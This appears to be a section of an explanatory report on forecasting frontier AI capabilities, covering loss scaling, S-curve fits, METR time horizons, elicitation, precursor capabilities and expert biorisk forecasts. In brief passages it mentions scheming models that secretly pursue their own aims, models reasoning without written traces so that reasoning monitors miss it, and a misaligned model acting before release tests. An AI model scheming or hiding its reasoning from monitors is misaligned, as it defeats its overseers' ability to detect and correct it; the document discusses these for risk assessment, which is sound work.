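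When loss fell sharply in 2026, general measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The mismatch is still a warning for forecasters, as is the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when ability rose a great deal while loss hardly moved.

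### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

Some complaints about Pachocki's proposal are technical. Loss per token depends on the developer's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If it splits the same page into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for this. Anyone with access to the models can easily correct for it by measuring loss per character or per byte instead.

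The choice of test text is a bigger problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of held-out text (text kept out of training). Ord also objects to measuring loss on code, because recent models train on more code than older ones did. This second objection seems more serious, because more code in the training data would improve only the newer models' scores. An unlucky sample of test text would tend to raise or lower all the scores together, since every model in the chart is tested on the same text.

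Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is somewhat reassuring. He tested 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the scores for the models' tokenizers. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, and his main result barely changed when he swapped one for another. Scores on single datasets agreed less well, so a developer should use several. He couldn't test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing their losses on other kinds of text.

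Loss doesn't capture the effects of post-training, whatever text it is measured on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that loss also leaves out reasoning at run time, since a model has the same perplexity whether it thinks for an hour before answering or answers at once.

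Ivanov estimated how much this matters using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among models with equal perplexity, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress would have happened with no improvement in perplexity (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Perplexity is therefore useful for forecasting general ability, provided that the forecaster also allows for gains from post-training.

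Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made the more basic objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. He is right about the abilities that matter most. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts are a partial exception, but they covered short exercises and linked success to compute. Pachocki does not name the abilities he expects in the range from 0.70 to 0.68, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Perplexity is most useful to an assessor as a sign that a model will be generally stronger, and forecasts of particular dangerous tasks need other evidence.

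### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

Even a forecast of loss can go wrong if training methods improve, as they did with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The new balance between model size and data lowered the loss by more than the example model would gain from ten times the compute, though this comparison favors Chinchilla a little because gains come more easily at Gopher's scale. Until then, most developers had followed a scaling law from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, under which most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. That law was wrong, and models came out weaker than they could have been.

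Forecasters usually convert such improvements into equivalent compute. If the example model's developer has found methods since the last run that make each operation three times as useful, the new model should perform like a 3 × 10^27 FLOP model trained with the old methods. Its predicted loss is then 1.759 instead of 1.771, which makes the improvement over its predecessor more than a third larger. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks that efficiency gains of this kind, rather than raw compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

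A developer can measure the gains from new training methods it already knows about by using them in its small runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast worked with small models that shared a training method with the large one. Errors come from methods that work at small scale but fail at large scale, or the reverse, and from improvements the team finds after making the forecast. It makes sense to redo the forecast whenever the training method changes.

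Reinforcement learning is a larger source of error, because the formula has no term for it. A developer could try to fit a separate curve by running small amounts of reinforcement learning on the predecessor and plotting test scores against compute. But a test score cannot go above 100%, so the curve must flatten somewhere, and small runs may not show where. The result also depends on the practice tasks and rewards, some of which the developer may not have built before pre-training starts. The new base model may also learn from them much faster than its predecessor did.

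The arrival of reasoning models, the last big change, shows how large a surprise could be. According to the research group Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users let them use more compute on each answer. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work.

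The jump may also come at different times for different companies. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research. Under either explanation, a forecast based only on Anthropic's earlier models would have been too low.

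### A forecast for the example model

The developer can now record rough estimates of general ability in its assessment file. Suppose the predecessor scored 150 on Epoch's index, and the example model will finish post-training a year later. The low estimate is 157, which assumes that the tenfold increase in compute adds nothing and that post-training improves at the rate Ivanov found. The middle estimate is 164, which follows Epoch's current trend. The high estimate is 178, which assumes that a new training method doubles that pace, as seems to have happened in 2024. Ivanov doubts whether his result applies to closed models like this one, and a developer with good data on its own post-training should use that data instead.

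The developer should also record the predicted loss in the file, because it can check this prediction long before the model is ready for any of the tests behind the index. The small runs predict the loss at each checkpoint as well as at the end of training. If the loss a quarter of the way through is clearly below the prediction, the developer should raise its estimates of general ability and bring forward its tests for dangerous capabilities. A loss that matches the prediction is weaker evidence of safety, since GPT-4o and o3 would have had about the same loss at this stage.

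## Can specific dangerous capabilities be predicted?

A developer can predict roughly how well a planned model will do on a particular test, as long as its earlier models already pass the test some of the time. In one back-test, the best method typically missed new frontier models' scores by about eight percentage points, and some of its forecasts were for only two months ahead. Forecasts are much weaker for tasks that no existing model can do. Even with a good forecast, the developer still has to judge how much harm the model could do outside the test.

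### From general ability to one task

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so odd results on a few of them hardly change it. But a dangerous task such as breaking into a hospital's network takes several skills, including reading unfamiliar code and recovering from a failed attempt, and weakness in any of them can make the attack fail. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a great deal on the task, perhaps because one saw more security code in training.

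David Owen had this problem in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He could predict models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks, but not on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Unlike loss, the success rate tends to stay near zero while models are weak, climb quickly as they improve, and then flatten near the top. A forecaster who sees only the flat part at the bottom has very little evidence for predicting the climb.

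### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly when only whole answers are scored, even if accuracy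 per digit has improved steadily.

The reply explains a lot of the jumps, but the danger can still rise suddenly even if the skills behind it improve smoothly, because an attack that gets nineteen steps right and the twentieth wrong may achieve nothing. The reply does give forecasters something smooth to measure. The developer of the example model could record how many steps of an attack the predecessor completes, instead of only whether it finishes.

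Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model answers correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability but answers wrongly. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one. Predicting only the right option's probability is easier, but that isn't the score people usually quote.

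Forecasters can often find a smooth measure of a dangerous skill before the skill itself appears, but not always. In practice, this matters more than whether emergence is "real", a debate that is now mostly over. On Hindsight Neglect, the task that broke the pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, results got worse with model size before they got better, so a forecast based on a smooth measure would have been wrong about the direction of change.

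### Fitting an S-curve

The simplest method is to fit a curve to the success rates of earlier models. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which has an S shape and never goes below 0% or above 100%. It becomes a straight line if the forecaster converts each success rate p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log10(training compute)

The slope, b, is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute.

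Suppose the example model's developer tests whether an agent can break into a series of practice networks. A small model trained with 10^25 FLOP succeeded 5% of the time, and the predecessor, trained with 10^26, succeeded 12% of the time. Their log-odds are −2.94 and −1.99, so the slope is 0.95 per tenfold increase in compute. Adding another 0.95 for the example model's 10^27 FLOP gives −1.04, which converts back to a 26% success rate, though this forecast depends heavily on the slope.

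| Slope | Log-odds at 10^27 FLOP | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.44 | 19% |
| 0.95 | −1.04 | 26% |
| 1.35 | −0.64 | 35% |

Two points are too few to show whether the logistic curve is the right one, because a curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two points. If success instead rose by seven percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, the forecast would be 19%, and if it multiplied by 2.4 each time, 29%. Testing a third model would help the developer choose among these curves. On the logistic curve, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should succeed 2% of the time. If it succeeded 4% of the time, progress has been speeding up, and the 26% forecast is probably too low.

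The scores also depend partly on luck. If each model attempted 100 tasks, the 5% and 12% are 5 and 12 successes, and a few more or fewer would change the slope of the line. The 95% interval for the example model then runs from 7% to 61%. Even with 1,000 tasks per model, it would run from 18% to 36%, and that still assumes the curve has the right shape.

The developer should therefore report a range and the conditions it applies to. An entry might read "26%, with a 95% range of 7% to 61%, for one attempt per task with the agent tools of June". Adding the chance of reaching a level that matters also helps, because an executive can act on that more easily than on a central estimate. For example, if the developer has decided that a 50% success rate calls for stronger safeguards, the same calculation gives about a 9% chance of reaching it.

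The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get in 95% of the time, but real attempts aren't independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The developer should record results task by task, because an average of 26% could describe a model that reliably breaks into a quarter of networks and never gets into the others.

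### Borrowing evidence from other companies' models

Few developers have trained enough large models to fit a good curve, so Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used about 100 existing public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on standard benchmarks to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination explained about 80% of the variation, as Pimpale and colleagues note, so it works as a rough measure of general ability. Ruan and colleagues then related compute to ability within each family of models, and used an S-curve to relate ability to success on the target task. They tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its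 scores on simpler tests.

The method is less useful before training because it can't make predictions about a new model family until somebody has tested at least one model from it. The example model has a predecessor, which helps, but extending that family's compute trend leaves out improvements in training methods and would probably underestimate the new model's capabilities.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting frontier models' benchmark scores. Some predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The others first predict a measure of general ability, then use an S-curve to convert that to a benchmark score. The measure was either the first principal component or Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of models' answers.

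They back-tested the methods on six benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and science. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second group's scores. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors on frontier models, in percentage points (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight).

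| Measure of ability in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With so few frontier models in each group, the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little. More surprisingly, release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods. Release date reflects better training methods as well as bigger runs, whereas the compute figures covered only pre-training. But a forecast based on release date is the same for every frontier model released in the same month, even if one has ten times the compute and much more biology data. The developer of the example model could use that forecast as a baseline and adjust it for its own plans.

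The team then used release date and Elo to forecast agents' scores on three tests about a year ahead, in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, they forecast 54% for a simple agent and 87% for the best agents. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

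The SWE-Bench forecast for the best agents was fairly accurate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method ignored the new reasoning models. They had also assumed that scores on this test could reach 100%, but a few flawed or ambiguous tasks can make the true maximum lower.

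Their forecasts of when models would reach a high score were much less precise. The best estimate for 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The interval for expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is little help to a developer deciding in the spring whether to build stronger security by the autumn.

### Fine-tuning small models

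None of these methods works well when every earlier model scores zero. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They trained small models a little further on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They repeated this with different amounts of data and fitted a curve to show how the point at which the ability appears shifts. They then extended the curve back to no extra training to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability.

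They tested this on four standard language benchmarks, including school mathematics and MMLU, the 57-subject exam. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That range is too short for the example model. A forecast for 10^27 FLOP would need a model trained with at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the example model's predecessor was trained with only 10^26.

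The developer could still use the method partway through the training run, or to study a smaller increase in scale. The developer would need examples of the dangerous task and would have to train small models to do it. Those models need the same protection against theft as any other dangerous model.

### Trends in the length of tasks

The best-known forecasts of AI agents' abilities are based on the length of the tasks agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model usually takes much less.

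METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on each task six times, fits an S-curve to the model's success against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. Plotting these lengths by model release date gives a trend that a forecaster can extend.

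That trend has sped up. METR earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not arrived yet.

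On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model then stood at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year-end. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If a work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the outcome by November was at the top of her range, and a single forecast from the long-run trend would have been about half the actual figure.

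The level of each horizon is much less certain than the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

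Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth came from models passing through this easier range, which is a reason for caution about extending the older part of the trend. Beyond 30 minutes, however, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, and today's horizons are well above 30 minutes.

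Task length suits cyber forecasts because a threat profile already lists the attacker's tasks, and a specialist can estimate how long each would take. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. So the developer of the example model might use METR's growth rate for a cyber forecast, but should measure the starting point on its own cyber tasks.

Suppose the predecessor has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on those tasks, and the example model will be ready a year later. The new model's horizon would be 33 hours if horizons double every seven months, or about 100 hours if they double every 3.6 months. If the hardest part of the ransomware attack takes a skilled person 60 hours, the developer can't rule out that the model could do it. If the 10-hour estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to 14 to 230 hours.

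### Weak elicitation

Errors in the scores of earlier models carry over into forecasts based on them. A common cause is weak elicitation, which is failing to get a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it poor tools or unclear instructions. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent, while the best public agent using the same model got 62.2%.

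That is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, more than the 0.95 the example model gains on the break-in test from ten times the compute. If better tools helped as much on that test, the forecast would rise from 26% to 54%. The gain may not carry over to other tests, but a developer that improved its tools between testing the predecessor and testing the new model would see a jump it hadn't forecast.

Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy, developers work out how scores on tests of hazardous abilities change with elicitation effort as well as with compute. To conclude that a model can't do a task, they must try as hard to get the model to do it as someone who had stolen the full weights might, including by training it further on harmful tasks. They must also write a safety case before each increase in scale. They repeat the whole evaluation at least every six months,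 and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested. The example model would pass that threshold about 40% of the way through its run, or sooner if its training methods are better than its predecessor's.

Even a rough curve of scores against elicitation effort is useful because it shows whether scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time. If they were, the predecessor's true ability is unknown, and so is the starting point for the forecast.

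### Saturated tests and new training methods

A test is saturated when models score too high on it for their results to show which is more capable. When METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were hard enough to show where the model's limit was. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

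Technical choices also affect results more when models are near a test's ceiling. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its fitting method in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help until models master those too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that models keep outgrowing tests because benchmarks "degrade faster than they can be replaced." A developer should therefore choose tests on which the predecessor still does badly, and build harder ones before the run ends.

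New training methods can make forecasts of particular skills wrong, as well as forecasts of general ability. One example is the faster growth since 2024 in the length of tasks models can do. Another forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that by 2028 models would be able to do tasks longer than 7 minutes without writing out their reasoning. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

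The example model's training data also contains much more biology material than earlier models had, which could raise its biology scores well above a curve fitted to those models. Small runs with the new mix would show some of the effect. The developer should widen the forecast range for biology more than for, say, general mathematics, where the training data has changed less.

A developer can also check its forecasting methods on past models before trusting them with the next one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a useful design. It calibrated each way of estimating ability on models from one half-year and tested it on models from the next. It included weak models as well as strong ones, so that a method that always guessed high would do badly. A developer's back-test also needs weak models, so that a method that always predicts danger would do badly.

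### Test scores and real harm

Even if a developer predicts a benchmark score accurately, it still has to work out what harm a model with that score could do in the real world. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that come closer to measuring harm than a benchmark does. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on a skill that experts think is currently an obstacle for attackers, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation has novices carry out a harmless version of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compares how often they succeed. These tests take people, time and money, so a developer will rarely have results from enough models to fit a curve. Developers therefore usually forecast a benchmark score and infer the risk from it.

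Benchmarks probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it treats forecasts from benchmarks as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well outside them. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a work week, agents now finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons estimated from benchmarks at an 80% success rate are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

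Part of the gap comes from judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, and is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

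Applying the same discount to every danger would be risky. Hacking is much more like the tasks on which models do best, because an attacker can usually tell within seconds whether a break-in has worked. An attacker can also try thousands of targets and ignore the failures, while an employer needs an agent that succeeds at the specific job it is given. Growing a pathogen, by contrast, is slow, messy work that depends on equipment and practical skill. The developer of the example model therefore has less reason to discount a high score for breaking into networks than a high score on written biology questions.

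## What do comparable models, warning signs and expert forecasts add?

Fitting a curve requires test results from several earlier models, but for many dangers a developer has results from one model or none. The developer can still learn from comparable models, warning signs in weaker models and experts. These sources also help estimate things that no benchmark measures, such as how much an AI model would raise the risk of an epidemic. However, they are less precise than a fitted curve, and most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

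### Adjusting from a comparable model

The example model's main proxy is its predecessor, so the developer has to estimate how much each difference between the two will affect capabilities. The obvious differences are in compute, training data and tools. NIST also tells developers to consider the resources available to build the model. A team with three times the budget for reinforcement learning will probably produce a more capable model from the same pre-trained model.

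Where possible, the developer should measure one difference at a time. Suppose the predecessor answers 30% of the questions on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The developer tests it again with the better tools planned for the new model, and it gets 36%. To measure the effect of the extra biology data, the developer trains two small models that differ only in whether they get that data. The model without it scores 12%, and the model with it scores 18%. The developer then adds up the gains in log-odds, as in the S-curve forecasts, because a six-point gain is a larger improvement near the bottom of the scale than in the middle.

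| Adjustment | Evidence | Log-odds so far | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Predecessor's score | −0.85 | 30% |
| Better tools | Second test of the predecessor | −0.58 | 36% |
| Ten times the compute | Trend in older models (a gain of 0.60) | 0.02 | 51% |
| Extra biology data | Pair of small models (a gain of 0.48) | 0.50 | 62% |

If the extra data does nothing at full scale, the forecast is 51%. If it helps twice as much as it did in the small models, the forecast is 73%. Either could happen, because a large model might already have learned most of what the papers contain, or might learn from papers that are too difficult for a small one. If each older model had more biology data than the one before, the forecast also double counts some of the data's effect, because the trend in the third row already includes part of the effect in the fourth.

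A troubleshooting test could also miss the most worrying effect of new data. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people miss. NIST would address this kind of problem by letting experts experiment freely with checkpoints during training, looking for misuse that nobody had listed.

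The extra code is harder to adjust for, because it could improve many abilities at once and the predecessor never worked for days at a time. A rival's newer agent may be the better proxy here. The developer won't know how the rival trained it, but can test the public version and study how people have misused it. If the developer would predict a 40% score on a cyber test from the predecessor and 65% from the rival's agent, its forecast range should include at least both figures.

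### Precursor capabilities

A precursor capability is a lesser ability that people expect a model to have before it has a dangerous one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these as "but for" skills, without which the model could not do the dangerous thing at all. It proposes arranging them in zones along a gradient, from basic abilities up to "red lines", where the risk becomes unacceptable. Apollo illustrates the idea with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. For attacks on computer networks, a chain might look like this:

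1. The model can explain a known flaw in a program.
2. It can find new flaws in small programs.
3. It can use a flaw to break into a practice machine.
4. It can work its way from one machine to others across a practice network.
5. It can attack a well-defended network from start to finish without help.

A developer whose only threshold is at step 5 gets no warning. If it maps the whole chain, it can add a safeguard at each step, such as closer monitoring of staff use at step 3 and stronger security for the weights at step 4. Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI institutes about a precursor as soon as they identify it, before they release the model.

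The "but for" idea works best when the model acts alone. A criminal gang with one good hacker may need help only with step 2, because the hacker can do the rest. So for misuse, the developer has to ask which steps each kind of attacker can already do.

Precursors can also appear years earlier than forecast. One example is the ability to reason without writing anything down, which matters because developers monitor agents partly by reading their written reasoning. Forecasters expected models to complete 30-minute tasks this way by the end of the decade, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra was roughly at that level in 2026. A developer that had planned to replace this kind of monitoring by 2030 would have lost most of its preparation time.

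### When the warning comes too late or not at all

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers rely on precursors too much. The method assumes that precursors exist, that testers can measure them, and that they appear well before the danger does. The warning can fail in three ways:

- The tests are too far apart, and the model gains both the precursor and the dangerous ability between two of them.
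- The precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together.
- The dangerous ability arrives first, or without the precursor ever appearing.

Developers try to compensate for widely spaced tests by assuming a safety buffer, a minimum gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart found this assumption stated in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and implied in OpenAI's framework. Each test result then holds for a certain amount of further scaling, and the developer tests again before reaching that limit. Some policies measure the gap in effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods.

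Suppose the example model's run uses 10^25 FLOP a day for 100 days. The developer tests a checkpoint on day 10, at 10^26 FLOP, and finds nothing, but the precursor appears the next day. The developer believes the dangerous ability needs about six times as much compute as the precursor, so it expects that ability around day 60. If the developer tests each time compute quadruples, it finds the precursor on day 40 and has 20 days to respond. If it tests each time compute doubles, it finds the precursor on day 20 and has 40 days.

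If the true gap is only threefold, the danger arrives at around day 30. Testing at every quadrupling then gives the warning ten days too late, while testing at every doubling still gives ten days' notice. More frequent tests are therefore a good defence against a smaller gap than expected.

Warning signs don't help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, because the model already has the dangerous ability when a test finds the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a third factor could cause both, and better tools are a plausible one. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. A jump like that could take a model through several steps of the chain in an afternoon, with no extra training compute.

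Frequent tests for the precursor don't help either if the dangerous ability appears without it, because the results will keep coming back negative. The developer has to test for the dangerous ability directly and, whatever the results, take some precautions, such as containment and strong security for the weights. A thorough test before release might still be early enough to prevent misuse, but it would be too late to stop a misaligned model that acts before then.

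Faster research also shortens any buffer measured in months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. At double speed, a six-month buffer lasts three months, which is too short for a security team that still needs five months to finish its work.

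Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current tests cannot reliably forecast the capabilities of future models. They are right that a missing precursor doesn't prove safety. Still, a developer can back-test the use of precursors as warning signs by recording the order in which abilities appeared in old checkpoints. If one ability appeared well before the next in every earlier model, it will probably do so again, unless the new model's data or training differs a lot. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative red lines, with a commitment to halt if a test or forecast crosses one.

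### What biology experts predicted

Experts can estimate both a model's test score and the chance of harm. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

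The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. That rose to 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

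By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3% when the study came out. But the test result may not have caused the whole increase. AI matching virologists that early would also mean that AI was progressing quickly in general, and some experts may have raised their estimates for that reason.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An AI developer can put only the first of these safeguards in place itself.

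A later trial casts doubt on the link between test scores and practical help. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results.

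| Median forecast of novices' success | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected much slower progress on the written test and much better results from the novices. In the second survey, the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were far weaker than the example model would be, so it offers little reassurance about that model. The developer should forecast the model's biology score and the practical help it would give separately, and could repeat the trial with the predecessor to see how the two are related now.

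### The record on AI progress

Panels that forecast overall AI progress have mostly underestimated how fast it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest website. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from its expert panel, LEAP. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

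| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers: AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
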